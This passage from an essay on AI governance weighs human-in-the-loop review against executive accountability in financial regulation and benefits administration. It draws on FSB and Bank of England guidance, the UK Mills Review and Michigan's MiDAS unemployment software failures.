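*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to keep someone accountable for the overall process than to have a person check single outputs. The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists human approval of every decision as one of several forms of oversight, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed. Another form is "human-in-command", in which a person decides how much autonomy the system gets and sets its limits. Under the draft, institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

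British financial firms already work under a law of this kind, the Senior Managers Regime, which makes a named executive answerable for each important part of the business. After the Mills Review of AI in consumer finance, the Financial Conduct Authority is leaving the regime unchanged, according to *Report issued by the Mills Review* by the law firm A&O Shearman, which expects guidance on how the regime applies to autonomous AI. *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, by the law firm TLT, describes the review's forecast that people will gradually move from doing tasks to granting permissions and overseeing results.

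The argument for this approach is that responsibility should lie with whoever has the power to fix the problem. A caseworker can reject one inquiry but can't change the model, the threshold or the size of the queue, while the head of the office can change all of them. Holding the head responsible also makes it harder to blame the caseworker for a bad system. The approach fits the evidence that reviewers often fail because of how their employers organise the work.

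But an executive may know even less than the caseworker about the rule the model learned, and punishing someone afterwards doesn't return a claimant's rent money. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), some participants found a human in the loop hard to reconcile with AI agents and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits. They may well be right, but they came from firms that the Bank regulates, which would save money if fewer human checks were required. A bank also bears much of the loss when its trading system fails, which gives it a reason to supervise the system well. A benefits office lacks that reason, because the claimant bears the loss when the office wrongly stops a payment.

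Regulators still support human approval. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance, published in October, calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses and for clear triggers that make an agent seek a person's approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board also dropped its draft recommendation that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Requiring human approval is compatible with holding an executive accountable, since that executive is the natural person to decide which actions need approval.

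### The case for keeping people in high-stakes decisions

Some critics would go further and refuse to let any system make high-stakes decisions without a person. They argue that automated systems can do harm quickly and at scale, that appeals are weak, and that someone who loses their income is owed a decision by a person who has considered their situation. These arguments don't depend on people being more accurate than machines.

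From 2013 to 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, in many cases without any human involvement. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that the state later reviewed 22,427 decisions the software had made alone and found 93% of them wrong. Many people missed the deadline to appeal because the notices went to online accounts they no longer used. Programmers had written the software's rules by hand, so better labels would not have helped. A caseworker who read even a few dozen files would probably have noticed that something was badly wrong.

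There are also serious arguments against requiring human review. Reviewers can add errors to a system that is already accurate, and if they have to sign off on everything, they may approve decisions without checking them. Review also causes delays that can harm people. If a caseworker has to approve all 10,000 claims before anyone is paid, honest claimants will wait weeks for money they need now. Refusing to automate emergency braking would cause more collisions.

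Much of this conflict disappears if the rule depends on how the decision affects the person. The benefits office could let software approve claims and pay them at once, but suspend payments only after a caseworker has read the file and approved the suspension. A claimant whose payments are wrongly stopped can lose their home, whereas the office can recover some of the money it pays out by mistake. Under this rule the caseworker has about ten files to read each week instead of about 190, which leaves time for inquiries such as phoning the grandmother.
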